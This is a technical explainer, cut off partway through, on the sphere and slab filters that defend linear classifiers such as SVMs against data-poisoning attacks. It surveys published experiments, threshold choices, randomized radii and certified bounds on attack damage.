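# Sphere and slab defenses against poisoning of linear classifiers

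## Poisoned training data and linear classifiers

The sphere and slab defenses filter a labelled training set before a linear classifier is trained on it. They are meant to limit the harm from data poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious examples to the training set to damage the model. Both use the class centroids, the average position of the examples in each class. The sphere defense discards examples that lie too far from the centroid of their labelled class. The slab defense does the same but measures distance only along the line joining the two centroids. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) defined both defenses in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* and asked how much harm an attacker could still do to a model trained on the filtered data.

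Poisoning is a risk whenever training data comes from untrusted sources. Spam filtering is the usual example because users supply the e-mails and, by marking or deleting them, many of the labels. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, describe spammers who add innocent words to their messages so that a filter trained on them can no longer distinguish spam from ordinary mail. The paper studies only linear models, partly because they are still used in malware detection and recommendation, and partly because attacks on even these simplest models remain poorly understood.

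### Linear classifiers and the hinge loss

A linear classifier takes an example represented as a list x of d numbers, called features. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If θ is the list of weights, this total is θ·x, and its sign gives the predicted label, either +1 or −1. The weights determine a flat boundary between the two labels, which is a line when there are two features and a hyperplane when there are more. Many versions also add a constant to the total, called the bias term, so that the boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin.

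Training means choosing θ. The obvious goal would be to make as few mistakes as possible on the training set, but minimizing a raw count of mistakes is computationally hard. Practitioners minimize a stand-in, most often the hinge loss:

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − yθ·x)

The margin is yθ·x, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A point with a margin of 1 or more has a hinge loss of zero. A point with a margin of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 even though the model classifies it correctly, and a point with a margin of −5 has a loss of 6. A linear support vector machine (SVM) is the classifier that minimizes the average hinge loss over the training set, usually plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² that keeps the weights small.

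The hinge loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in θ, so a descent algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The loss also grows without limit as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, which an attacker can exploit with very few points.

### What one distant point can do

In a simple example, the clean data are 100 points with a single feature, fifty at x = 1 with label +1 and fifty at x = −1 with label −1. The weight θ = 1 classifies them all correctly with zero loss. An attacker then adds one point at x = 200 with label −1, which has a loss of 201 at θ = 1. Shrinking θ to zero reduces the total loss to 101, because every point then has a loss of 1. The total reaches its minimum of 100.5 at θ = −0.005, where the poisoned point has zero loss and all the remaining loss is from the clean points. This classifier predicts the wrong label for all 100 clean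 points. Penalizing large weights would not prevent this, because the ruined classifier has a smaller weight than the good one.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of 1 per point, or n + 1 in total with n clean points and one poisoned one, so the trained model's total loss cannot exceed n + 1. Suppose the attacker places the poisoned point at distance R from the origin, in a direction u of their choice, and labels it −1. Its loss is 1 + Rθ·u whenever θ·u is positive, so θ·u can be at most n/R. As R grows, the model can put almost no positive weight on the direction u.

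Steinhardt and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that a single point can sometimes change an unfiltered model arbitrarily, but neither studies quite the same setting. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) shows that a teacher who writes the entire training set needs only one example to make an SVM learn any given decision boundary, or two if the model has a bias term. That training set has no honest data to counteract the teacher's examples. *Resilient Linear Classification* (Park, Weimer and Lee, 2017) does include honest data. It proves that for linear classifiers with a convex loss, including SVMs and logistic regression, an attacker who rewrites one training point can make the model misclassify every clean point of a class. But this attacker alters points instead of adding them, and the proof chooses the dataset as well as the attack, so the theorem doesn't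 predict what would happen on a typical dataset. It does help trace the vulnerability to the convex loss, because the corresponding condition for total failure is much harder to meet when a linear classifier minimizes the raw number of mistakes. The attacker must then tamper with half of one class, or with as many points in total as the smaller class contains.

Experiments had already shown a milder version of the effect. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained each SVM on 100 images of two handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0). They copied an image from one class, flipped its label, and moved it step by step in the direction that most increased the SVM's loss on separate validation data, refitting after each step. In the runs they show, this one point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label without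 moving the image had much less effect. Biggio and colleagues also had to limit how far the point could move, because a linear SVM's validation loss has no upper bound. However, one point in 100 is a large share, and Suya and colleagues later criticized early evaluations for relying on such small samples.

### The game between attacker and defender

To say what a filter is worth, one has to fix what the attacker may do. Steinhardt and colleagues set the problem up as a game:

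1. A clean training set of n labelled points comes from the true distribution of the data.
2. The attacker looks at the clean set and adds εn poisoned points.
3. The defender receives the combined set without knowing which points are which, filters it, and trains a classifier on what remains.
4. The classifier faces fresh clean data. The attacker wants its loss there to be high and the defender wants it to be low.

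The attacker's budget, ε, is the number of poisoned points the attacker can add, as a fraction of the number of clean points. With 13,007 clean points, a budget of 3% allows 390 poisoned points, and a budget of 30% allows 3,902, which is 23% of the combined data.

The attacker in this game knows the clean training data, the filter and the training algorithm. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, also give the attacker the test set. Steinhardt and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that security engineers have long regarded reliance on secrecy as bad practice, and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer a system's details. Biggio and colleagues concede that knowing the exact training data is generally unrealistic, but note that an attacker could collect a substitute set from the same source and use that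 instead.

If no attacker in this game can do much harm with a given budget, then an attacker with the same budget who knows less can't either. But a successful attack in the game doesn't show that a real attacker with partial knowledge could have found it.

The attacker may add points but may not alter or delete existing ones. This assumption fits many real systems. Product reviews, user feedback and insurance claims come from outside, and anyone with an account can contribute, whereas changing an existing record requires breaking into the system. Biggio and colleagues make the same point about malware collections, which often take in samples from public repositories and decoy machines.

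The restriction leaves out some plausible attackers. Park and colleagues imagine an intruder in a hospital network who can read all the records but can write only to those from certain vulnerable devices. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who changes only labels and knows only that the victim will fit some linear classifier. They argue that labels are an easy target because organizations often get them from external sources and errors in them are common. On a dataset of pen-written digits, their software found a test image of a 0 that a linear classifier could label as a 4 after two of the thousands of training labels were changed. Changing a label amounts to deleting a good point and inserting a bad one, so a guarantee that covers only insertions does not apply.

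### Ruining the model or changing one decision

Attackers also differ in their goals. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to raise the overall error rate on ordinary test data. Steinhardt and colleagues compare this to a denial-of-service attack, since it makes the model useless. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change a particular decision while affecting the model's other behavior as little as possible. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the bank's model approves the applicant's loan. Subpopulation attacks fall between the two and are meant to cause errors on a defined group of cases.

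Researchers have studied the sphere and slab filters mainly against indiscriminate attacks, and nearly all the numbers in the later sections concern these. Steinhardt and colleagues chose these attacks because they damage the model broadly and interfere with the basic statistical properties of learning, which is more a scientific reason than a claim of realism. Suya and colleagues made the same choice but acknowledge that targeted and subpopulation attacks may be closer to what real attackers want. A low overall error rate is weak evidence that a defense would stop the loan applicant, whose success would add only one error.

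### Data sanitization and the feasible set

Removing suspicious points before training is called data sanitization. Papers on poisoned classifiers usually trace the idea to *Casting out Demons* (2008), a network security paper by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues. It concerns a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic already contains a worm, the detector learns to treat the worm as normal.

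Their remedy was to cut the training traffic into slices of a few hours, train a small model on each slice, and have these "micro-models" vote on every packet. They removed packets that too many micro-models flagged as abnormal and trained the final detector on the rest. An earlier workshop paper, *Data Sanitization* by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, reports a test on traffic containing 99 worm packets. The Anagram detector caught none of them when trained on the raw traffic and all 99 when trained on the cleaned traffic, while its false alarm rate rose from 0.07% to 0.10%. A second detector, Payl, went from catching none to catching 76, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.84% to 6.64%.

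The method relies on attacks being rare and short-lived, so that most slices are free of any given attack. Cretu and colleagues acknowledged that a long-lasting attack could contaminate every slice and corrupt the vote. Defenders of classifiers face the same problem when they estimate what is normal from data that the attacker has partly supplied.

For classifiers, Steinhardt and colleagues describe any such filter by its feasible set F, the set of all labelled points that the filter would let through. Write D_c for the clean points and D_p for the poisoned ones. The defender then trains on the part of the combined data that falls inside F:

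θ̂ = argmin over θ of the sum of ℓ(θ; x, y) for all (x, y) in (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F

A poisoned point outside F is wasted, so the attacker looks for the most damaging points inside it. Any sensible limit on distance would remove the point at x = 200 in the example above, and the attacker would have to use points nearer the clean data, and probably more of them. But a tight F also removes legitimate but unusual examples.

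The attacker's influence over the feasible set F depends on which centroids the filter uses. An oracle filter uses the true class centroids, computed without poisoned data, so the attacker cannot change F. Real defenders do not have these centroids, but Steinhardt and colleagues study the oracle as a limiting case, reasoning that if an attacker can beat even this filter, there is cause for worry. A data-dependent filter computes its centroids from the clean and poisoned training data combined. Defenders can build this filter in practice, but the attacker can try to shift F by choosing which poisoned points to add.

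### The four datasets

Most of the evidence comes from four two-class problems that Steinhardt and colleagues used in 2017 and Koh and colleagues reused a year later. MNIST-1-7 consists of the 1s and 7s from a standard collection of handwritten digits, with one feature per pixel. Dogfish consists of photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from the image-recognition network Inception-v3. Enron consists of e-mails, 30% of them spam, and IMDB consists of favorable and unfavorable film reviews. For both text collections, the features record how often each word appears in a document. Koh and colleagues measured the error rates in the table for an SVM trained only on clean data.

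| Dataset | Training points | Features | Permitted feature values | Clean SVM test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0 to 1 | 0.7% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | any real number | 1.3% |
| Enron | 4,137 | about 5,100 | whole numbers from 0 up | 2.9% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | whole numbers from 0 up | 11.9% |

The feature count for Enron is approximate because Steinhardt and colleagues report 5,166 distinct words, while Koh and colleagues report 5,116 for the same number of e-mails. The difference is about 1% and does not affect anything that follows.

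The ratio of training points to features matters more. MNIST-1-7 has over sixteen training points for every feature, while IMDB has more than three features for every training point. Dogfish has similar numbers of each, and Koh and colleagues remark that an attacker may be able to exploit overfitting there. Overfitting is the tendency of a model with many weights to fit chance patterns in its training set. IMDB is also the hardest of the four datasets to classify even without poisoning.

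Limits on feature values constrain an attacker even without a filter. Every pixel in MNIST-1-7 lies between 0 and 1, so no valid image can be further than 28 (the square root of 784) from the all-zero image, and an attacker cannot use a very distant point. An e-mail, by contrast, can repeat one word ten thousand times. With no filter and a poisoning budget of 3%, the strongest attacks that Suya and colleagues tried raised the error of a linear SVM by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, about 9 on Dogfish and more than 30 on Enron. They attribute most of the difference to how well separated the classes are, how tightly each class is clustered, and how large the set of permitted poisoned points is. A filter can shrink that set, but it can do little about the separation or clustering of the classes.

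## The sphere and slab rules

The sphere and slab filters shrink the set of permitted poisoned points in different ways. Write μ_y for the centroid of a point's labelled class and μ_−y for the centroid of the opposite class. Steinhardt and colleagues define the filters as follows:

Sphere: keep (x, y) if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

Slab: keep (x, y) if |(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences across all features. The left side of each inequality is the point's score, and the thresholds r_y and s_y may differ between the classes. Moving a point at right angles to the line joining the centroids does not change its slab score.

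With either filter, the defender goes through five steps:

1. Average the points labelled + to get μ+, and the points labelled − to get μ−.
2. Score every training point against the centroid of its labelled class.
3. Compare the score with the threshold for that class.
4. Discard the point if its score is over the threshold.
5. Train the classifier on the points that remain.

The filters don't have access to a point's true class, so they score an image of a 7 labelled 1 by its distance from the average 1. A typical 7 is far from that average, so both filters can catch crude label flipping. A mislabelled point that lies between the two classes is more likely to pass.

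### A two-dimensional example

Suppose μ+ = (2, 0) and μ− = (−2, 0), so the line joining the centroids is the horizontal axis. The radius is 3.5 and the slab threshold is 8 for both classes. The difference μ+ − μ− is (4, 0), so the slab score of a point labelled + is four times its horizontal distance from μ+.

| Point labelled + | Distance from μ+ | Slab score | Sphere | Slab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
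| (−1, 0) | 3 | 12 | keeps | rejects |
| (2, 4) | 4 | 0 | rejects | keeps |
| (0, 2.8) | 3.44 | 8 | keeps | keeps |

The point at (−1, 0) is three quarters of the way from μ+ to the opposite centroid, yet it is still inside the sphere. The point at (2, 4) is further from μ+, but its displacement is at right angles to the centroid line, so its slab score is zero. The point at (0, 2.8) passes both filters, although it lies exactly on the edge of the slab. Koh and colleagues keep only scores strictly below the threshold, so they would reject it, but few points in real data fall exactly on a threshold.

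On a plot, the sphere for the + class is a disc of radius 3.5 around (2, 0), and the slab is a vertical strip from 0 to 4 on the horizontal axis. The strip for the − class runs from −4 to 0. With more than two features, the disc becomes a ball and the strip becomes the region between two parallel hyperplanes.

### What each filter misses

The sphere sets the same limit in every direction, which makes it very permissive when there are many features. Suppose there are 10,000 features, and each varies independently around its class average with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical clean point is only about 0.1 from its class centroid in any one direction but about 10 from it overall (the square root of 10,000 × 0.01), so a sphere that keeps typical clean points needs a radius of about 10 or more. If the two centroids are 4 units apart, an attacker can move a point 10 units from its own centroid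 along the line between them, which puts it 6 units beyond the opposite centroid. A slab that allows three standard deviations along that line would limit the point to 0.3 units from its own centroid in that direction.

The slab rule uses the centroid line because it is the direction in which the classes differ on average. A point labelled + that lies deep among the − points contradicts what the classifier should learn. Koh and colleagues describe the slab as looking for outliers only in the dimension relevant to the classification, whereas the sphere weights every dimension equally.

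The slab does not limit how far a point can lie in any other direction. In the two-dimensional example, if the slab were the only defense, an attacker could add a point labelled + at (0, −1000), which has a score of 8. As with the distant points described earlier, retraining would push a positive weight on the second feature almost to zero. Another point labelled + at (0, 1000) would do the same to a negative weight.

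The slab cannot protect the weight on a feature whose average is the same in both classes, such as the second feature. Losing that feature can still reduce the classifier's accuracy. For example, it might record a measurement error that also affects the first feature, in which case a good classifier would use it as a correction.

### The scale of the slab score

The slab formula does not divide by D, the distance between the centroids, so the score is the distance moved along the line multiplied by D. A threshold s therefore permits s/D units of movement. In the example, the centroids are 4 units apart, so a threshold of 8 permits 2 units.

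The movement a fixed threshold permits therefore depends on the distance between the centroids. Setting s = 8 permits only 1 unit of movement when the centroids are 8 units apart, but 4 units when they are 2 units apart, which is enough to carry a point 2 units past the opposite centroid. The threshold is loosest when the classes are closest together, which is also when the defender can least tolerate it.

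This has no effect if the defender chooses the threshold to discard a set percentage of each class, because dividing all the scores in a class by the same number doesn't change their order. The scale matters when the defender reuses a threshold s that was set for a different pair of centroids.

### Using both filters together

Each filter lets through some poisoned points that the other can reject, so Steinhardt and colleagues keep only points that pass both. In the example, the accepted region for the + class is the part of the disc between the vertical lines at 0 and 4.

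How much each filter contributes depends on the classifier. For a classifier with weights θ, the worst point an attacker can add with the label + is the accepted point with the highest hinge loss. The table gives that loss for three choices of θ.

| Weights θ | Sphere alone | Slab alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 3.95 | no limit | 3.87 |
| (0, 1) | 4.50 | no limit | 4.50 |

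Adding the slab to the sphere cuts the worst loss from 2.5 to 1 when the classifier puts all its weight on the centroid line. If the classifier relies equally on the second feature, the slab makes almost no difference, and only the sphere keeps the loss finite.

For each label, the combined region is convex, which means that the line segment between any two accepted points contains only accepted points. A ball is convex, and so is the region between two parallel hyperplanes. Their overlap is also convex, because if two points lie in both regions, so does the segment between them.

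The worst point is easy to find because the problem is convex. Steinhardt and colleagues note that maximizing the hinge loss amounts to minimizing the margin, yθ·x. Within the sphere and slab limits, this is a convex quadratic program, a standard type of problem that existing software solves reliably. They solve it once for each label and take the point with the higher loss.

Convexity also helps attackers. An attacker who improves a poisoned point in small steps will sometimes push it outside the accepted region and have to bring it back. Koh and colleagues point out that a convex region has exactly one point closest to any given point outside it, and that a general-purpose solver can find it efficiently.

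The property does not hold for text if the attacker must submit whole-number word counts. The midpoint between an e-mail that contains a word once and an e-mail that omits it would contain half a word. With this restriction, the quadratic program becomes an integer program, which can take far more computation to solve.

### The slab as a loss filter with a fixed direction

Koh and colleagues compare the slab with another defense, the loss filter, which discards the points with the highest loss under a model trained on the unfiltered dataset. For a linear classifier, the loss of a point with a given label depends only on θ·x, its position along a single direction. The slab also measures position along a single direction, but it uses the line between the centroids rather than a direction learned by training.

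A learned direction can capture relationships between features that the centroids miss, but the defender learns it from data that includes the poison. Koh and colleagues argue that if an attacker puts many poisoned points in nearly the same place, training strongly favors fitting them, and their loss falls. The slab is less vulnerable to this because a small share of poisoned points can move a centroid only slightly if their distance from it is limited. With large budgets, the centroids do move, which turns the slab's direction.

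The comparison is also inexact because the slab has two sides. In the two-dimensional example, a point labelled + at (5, 0) has a slab score of 12, so the slab rejects it. But a classifier with weights (1, 0) gives the point a hinge loss of zero, so a loss filter based on this classifier would keep it. The slab therefore discards some clean points that are unusually far on the correct side of the boundary.

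### How much each filter contributes in practice

In 2018, Koh and colleagues examined how much each defense contributed against their influence attack, which repeatedly adjusts the poisoned points to raise the loss on test data. The attacker normally had to keep the poison inside both the sphere and the slab. The table shows the test error with a poisoning budget of 1%, or 130 points on MNIST-1-7 and 18 on Dogfish.

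| Dataset | No poison | Attack limited by sphere and slab | Attack without the slab limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | little change | 4% |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | 5% | 8% |

The slab also lowered the error by a few percentage points on Enron, but the attack did so much damage there that the reduction mattered less. On MNIST-1-7, the attack barely raised the error rate when the slab was used, but multiplied it by more than five without the slab.

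These figures measure the slab's effect as a limit on where the attacker puts the poison. Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know which defense to expect and so tried to evade all of them. They then ran each defense separately against the finished attack. This differs slightly from comparing a defender who uses only the sphere with one who uses both filters.

Koh and colleagues support the sphere rule with an argument instead of an error rate. They call the sphere essential because it bounds the distance between poisoned and clean points. The "no limit" entries in the earlier table show what happens without this bound.

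Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, found the slab more effective than the sphere for classifiers that make a small update after each new example instead of fitting the whole training set at once. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smoother loss than the SVM's, and computed the centroids from a separate clean dataset that the attacker could not alter. With 10% of the incoming examples poisoned, the slab was the most effective of their three filters on all four datasets, which included MNIST-1-7 and a version of IMDB with 100 features. On IMDB, the sphere did no better than a simple limit on distance from the origin.

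The two-dimensional example helps explain why. Each update adds a positive multiple of yx to the weights. The slab accepts + points only if their first coordinate is zero or more, and − points only if it is zero or less. The first coordinate of yx is therefore never negative, so an attacker cannot lower the classifier's weight on the first feature, let alone reverse it, with any number of accepted points. The sphere in the example does not prevent this because it has a radius of 3.5 and extends past the origin. Its radius would have to shrink to 2, which would discard many more clean points.

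Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for slabs narrow enough not to reach the origin. In their experiments, such a slab could block the attacker's target while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. But the guarantee covers only targets that require the classifier to move against the centroid direction. In the example, the attacker can still freely change the weight on the second feature.

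Wang and colleagues always combined the slab with a limit on ‖x‖, the distance from the origin, so their slab was never tested on a point like (0, −1000). Their results are therefore compatible with the claim that the sphere is essential. A fixed limit on ‖x‖ can supply the bound on distance that the slab lacks, so the defense needs such a bound but does not need to center it at the class centroid.

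## Setting the radius and the slab width

The sphere and slab rules do not specify the thresholds r_y and s_y. A radius of 3.5 may be loose for one dataset and far too tight for another, depending on how far ordinary points lie from their centroid. Defenders usually choose the thresholds with a percentile rule. They score all the points in a class, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and put the threshold where a chosen share of the class lies above it. The rule discards this share even if nobody has attacked. For example, to discard 5% of a class of 1,000 points, the defender puts the threshold between the 950th and 951st scores.

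Each class gets its own threshold because one class may vary much more than the other. Ou (2020), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, gives the example of a classifier that separates images with cats from images without them. The images without cats have little in common, so they scatter widely around their centroid. A single radius for both classes would mostly discard images without cats. With separate radii, both classes lose the same share of their images, but an attacker has much more room to place poisoned points with the "no cat" label.

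The two main studies chose very different shares of the data to remove. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest thresholds that remove 30% of the data, and they illustrate the filters with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data. Koh and colleagues removed 5% of each class. If the sphere and the slab each remove 30% of a class, together they remove between 30% and 60%, depending on how many points both remove. Koh and colleagues tested each defense separately, so each test removed only 5% of each class.

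### Percentiles of clean and mixed data

The studies also computed their percentiles on different data. An attacker cannot move a threshold set at a percentile of the clean data. With such a threshold, the filter might discard all of the poison or none of it, depending on where the attacker puts it. Setting the threshold this way requires clean data, which Steinhardt and colleagues had because they meant their analysis for the design stage, when a researcher can test a defense on a known dataset. A defender of a working system would need a trusted sample.

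Koh and colleagues computed the threshold from the clean and poisoned data together, as a real defender could. The share of points to discard then fixes the total number discarded, clean and poisoned combined. If the poisoned points score higher than the clean ones, the filter discards them first. It then keeps some clean outliers that it would otherwise have discarded, and the threshold moves outward. If the poisoned points score low, the filter discards only clean points, and the threshold moves slightly inward.

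### A removal count for IMDB

The IMDB training set has 12,500 reviews in each class, so a 3% budget allows 750 poisoned points. The table shows what removing 5% of the points can achieve in a class that receives poison.

| Placement of the poison | Points in the class | Points removed | Poison left if it scores highest | Clean points lost if poison scores lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 in one class | 13,250 | about 662 | about 88 | about 662 |
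| 375 in each class | 12,875 | about 644 | 0 | about 644 |

When all the poison is in one class, the filter removes fewer points from that class than there are poisoned points. Even if it ranks every poisoned point above every clean one, about 88 poisoned points stay in the training set.

These 88 points can be as far away as the attacker likes, because the threshold now falls among the poisoned points and the attacker controls where it is. Suppose the attacker puts all 750 points at slightly different distances around 10,000 units from the clean reviews. The centroid moves toward them by about 6% of that distance, so they still score highest. The filter discards the 662 most distant and keeps the rest, which are nearly as distant. A few such points can ruin an unfiltered SVM, and the sphere no longer provides the limit on distance that makes it essential.

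This can happen whenever poison makes up more than 5% of a class. On IMDB, that takes about 658 poisoned points in one class, a budget of 2.6%. A smaller class takes fewer points. About 1,240 of the Enron e-mails are spam, so 66 poisoned points labeled spam are enough, a budget of 1.6%. Koh and colleagues did not exploit this weakness, because their attacks keep the poison within limits computed largely from clean data. A defender can avoid it by discarding a larger share of points or by capping the radius at a fixed value.

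If the attacker splits the poison evenly between the classes on IMDB, the filter can remove all of it, along with about 269 clean reviews per class, but only if the poison scores highest. An attacker who knows the rule can place the points just inside the threshold. If all 750 are in one class, they only have to stay within the 94.7th percentile of the clean scores, instead of the 95th. The filter then removes 662 clean reviews and no poison.

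If the share is raised to 30%, the filter removes 3,975 points from that class, far more than a 3% attack could add. The attacker must then move the poison inside roughly the 70th percentile of the clean scores. How much this weakens the attack depends on how much the accepted region shrinks, and with many features the sphere may hardly shrink.

### Why a percentile radius is loose in high dimensions

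A sphere wide enough for typical clean points lets a poisoned point move very far in one direction, as in the earlier example with 10,000 features, and this distance grows with the number of features. If a class has d independent features, each with a variance of 1, a typical clean point is about √d from the centroid, which is 28 for MNIST-1-7 and 299 for IMDB. A poisoned point can be that many standard deviations from the centroid in a single direction, where a clean point would rarely be more than 3 away.

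Discarding more points barely helps. If the features also follow a normal distribution, the distances of clean points from the centroid have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, regardless of the number of features, so nearly all the clean points lie in a thin shell that contains both thresholds. The table gives the thresholds in standard deviations of a single feature, with the slab's threshold converted to distance along the centroid line.

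| Share discarded by each filter | Sphere radius, 784 features | Sphere radius, 89,527 features | Slab, either side of the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.2 | 300.4 | 1.96 |
| 30% | 28.4 | 299.6 | 1.04 |

Removing 30% of the clean data instead of 5% shrinks the sphere's radius by only 3% with 784 features, or 0.3% with 89,527, because the clean points lie in a thin shell, all at nearly the same distance from the center. The same change shrinks the slab's width by almost half, because the slab measures distance along a single direction, where the points don't form a thin shell.

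The extra distance gives a small amount of poison a large influence. During training, each point with a positive hinge loss pushes the weights in the direction yx, so a distant point pushes harder. Along a direction in which both class centroids are at zero, the clean points push by at most 0.8 each on average, even if they all push the same way. With a 3% budget, poison at 28 standard deviations adds a push of 0.84 per clean point, about as much as all the clean data could. At 299 standard deviations, it adds 9. The push stops once the model fits the poison, but by then the weights may have changed a lot.

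These figures are illustrative, and real word counts are not Gaussian. Most words are absent from most reviews, a few common words account for much of the variation, and some words tend to occur together. Long reviews also lie much further from the center than short ones. The distances therefore probably vary more than the thin shell suggests, and a stricter percentile would shrink the radius more than it does in the table.

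A weaker version of the argument doesn't need these assumptions. The average squared distance from the centroid equals the sum of the feature variances, so every feature that varies enlarges the sphere, even if it doesn't help tell the classes apart. This fits Steinhardt and colleagues' explanation that IMDB is vulnerable because its many irrelevant features enlarge the feasible set without a matching increase in the separation between the classes.

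### What tight thresholds cost

Removing 30% of the clean IMDB data discards 7,500 reviews, compared with 1,250 at 5%. If the attacker keeps all the poison inside the thresholds, the filter discards only clean points, and the poison becomes a larger share of what remains. Discarding a fraction q of the clean points in this case raises a budget of ε to ε/(1 − q). With 30% removed, a 3% budget becomes 4.3%, and a 30% budget becomes 43%.

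Both defenses also discard some kinds of points more than others. The sphere removes the most unusual members of each class, which may include very long reviews or e-mails in a minority language. Suppose 2% of legitimate e-mails are in a second language and all lie far from the centroid. A 5% filter could delete every one of them, and the classifier might then treat such messages as spam. The overall error rate would barely rise because these e-mails are so rare. The slab can remove clean points that lie toward the opposite class, and these difficult cases often determine where an SVM puts its boundary.

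Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) largely leave out the harm from removing clean points. They calculate the worst damage as if the defender trained on all the clean data plus the poison that passes the filter. They state that this is reasonable only if the filter does not remove important clean points. That assumption is much less safe at a 30% removal rate than at 5%.

Koh and colleagues make a similar simplification when they design their attacks. They note that it favors the defender, because an attacker might place poison so that the filter removes especially useful clean points. An attacker can do little of this through the percentile rule alone. In the IMDB example, adding 750 low-scoring points to a class increases the number of its clean points that the filter removes from 625 to only 662. To choose which clean points the filter removes, the attacker would have to move the centroids.

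Ou tested a sphere filter whose centroids came from clean data against an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. On MNIST-1-7, the filter preserved the classifier's accuracy only when it was strict enough to reject more than half of the incoming clean points. On Spambase, a collection of 4,601 e-mails, stricter filtering did not stop the accuracy from falling. Ou attributes this to the filter removing so many clean e-mails that the surviving poison gained influence.

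Ou says the MNIST-1-7 result contradicts the favorable 2017 findings and attributes the difference to the lost clean points. The missing slab could explain part of the disagreement. Ou used only the sphere, while Steinhardt and colleagues combined it with the slab, which made a large difference on this dataset in later experiments by Koh and colleagues.

### Randomizing the threshold

With a fixed threshold, the attacker also knows exactly where to put the poison. Ou and Samavi's *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) treats the choice of radius as a game. The attacker chooses how far from the centroid to put the poisoned points, and the defender chooses the filter's radius, each without seeing the other's choice. Poison that survives the filter does more damage the further it is from the centroid, but a smaller radius removes more clean points.

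They argue that a single radius is almost never stable in this game. If the defender always uses a radius of 10, the attacker puts all the poison at 10. The defender would then do better with 9.99, which removes all the poison and hardly any more clean points. The attacker can respond by moving to 9.99, and both keep moving inward until the poison is so close to the centroid that removing it isn't worth losing the clean points. The defender now does best to increase the radius a lot and recover those points, and the attacker moves back out.

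The exception is when poison stops being harmful at exactly the radius where further tightening starts to do more harm than good. Ou and Samavi consider this very rare. Ou's later results suggest that it depends on the filter and the dataset. For a filter based on principal components, which sets tighter limits in directions where the data vary less, a single threshold that discarded 30% of MNIST-1-7 appeared to be stable.

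When no single radius is stable, the defender can draw one at random. Suppose a poisoned point does 1 unit of damage at an inner radius and 2 at an outer radius, and the defender uses each radius half the time. A point at the inner radius always survives the filter, so its expected damage is 1. A point at the outer radius survives only half the time, so its expected damage is also 1, and the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over the other. This limits the expected damage as well as always using the inner radius would, but the filter removes the clean points between the two radii only half the time.

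Ou and Samavi's algorithm searches for a set of radii and probabilities with this balance. In their test on Spambase, the attacker again controlled 20% of the training data. The classifier's accuracy was 85.6% with two radii, which discarded 5.8% and 15.7% of the data and had nearly equal probabilities. Three radii raised it to 86.1%, and up to five added little more. The table compares the best single thresholds with randomized ones, both from Ou's thesis, which includes the three-radius result.

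| Dataset and source of centroids | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, randomized | Clean points lost, single | Clean points lost, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, mixed data | 84.8% | 86.1% | 20% | about 10.5% |
| Spambase, clean data | 83.5% | 82.7% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| MNIST-1-7, clean data | 91.5% | 92.8% | 0.02% | 10.6% |

Randomization's gain on Spambase with mixed-data centroids is 1.3 percentage points, or about 18 of the 1,381 test e-mails. A more finely tuned single threshold might close some of this gap, because the best single thresholds in Ou's tables all discard multiples of 10%, while the algorithm could choose values such as 9.4%.

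For the clean-centroid tests, Ou combined accuracy and the loss of clean points in one score, subtracting 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for every 1% of clean points lost. The randomized filter scored slightly higher than the single threshold on both datasets. On Spambase, it scored higher because it removed fewer clean e-mails, although accuracy fell. The MNIST-1-7 result is doubtful because the reported score doesn't match the stated penalty. Ou reports 91.8% for the randomized filter and 91.5% for the single threshold, but applying the penalty to the randomized filter's 10.6% loss gives 90.7%, which would put it below the single threshold.

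Randomization also protects only against an attacker who cannot see the radius the defender has drawn. In the game that Steinhardt and colleagues define, the attacker knows the filter, so the defender would have to keep the draw secret even if the probabilities were public. The benefit is also an average over many draws, so randomization is better suited to a spam filter retrained every day than to a model trained once, when an unlucky draw could let in the most distant poisoned points.

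## Computing a bound on the worst attack

A filter that stops one attack may fail against another, and nobody can test every attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore compute a certificate, which is an upper bound on the damage that any attack within a given budget can do. For an oracle filter, whose feasible set F the attacker cannot change, a short algorithm produces this bound and a strong attack to compare it with.

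### From test loss to training loss

The aim is to bound the highest test loss that any εn poisoned points can cause. Calculating it directly is impractical, because each candidate attack yields a different trained model. Steinhardt and colleagues replace the problem with an easier one by making three approximations:

1. They use the model's average loss on the clean training points in place of its test loss.
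2. They add the model's loss on the poisoned points that pass the filter.
3. They assume that the defender trains on all the clean points, including those the filter would discard.

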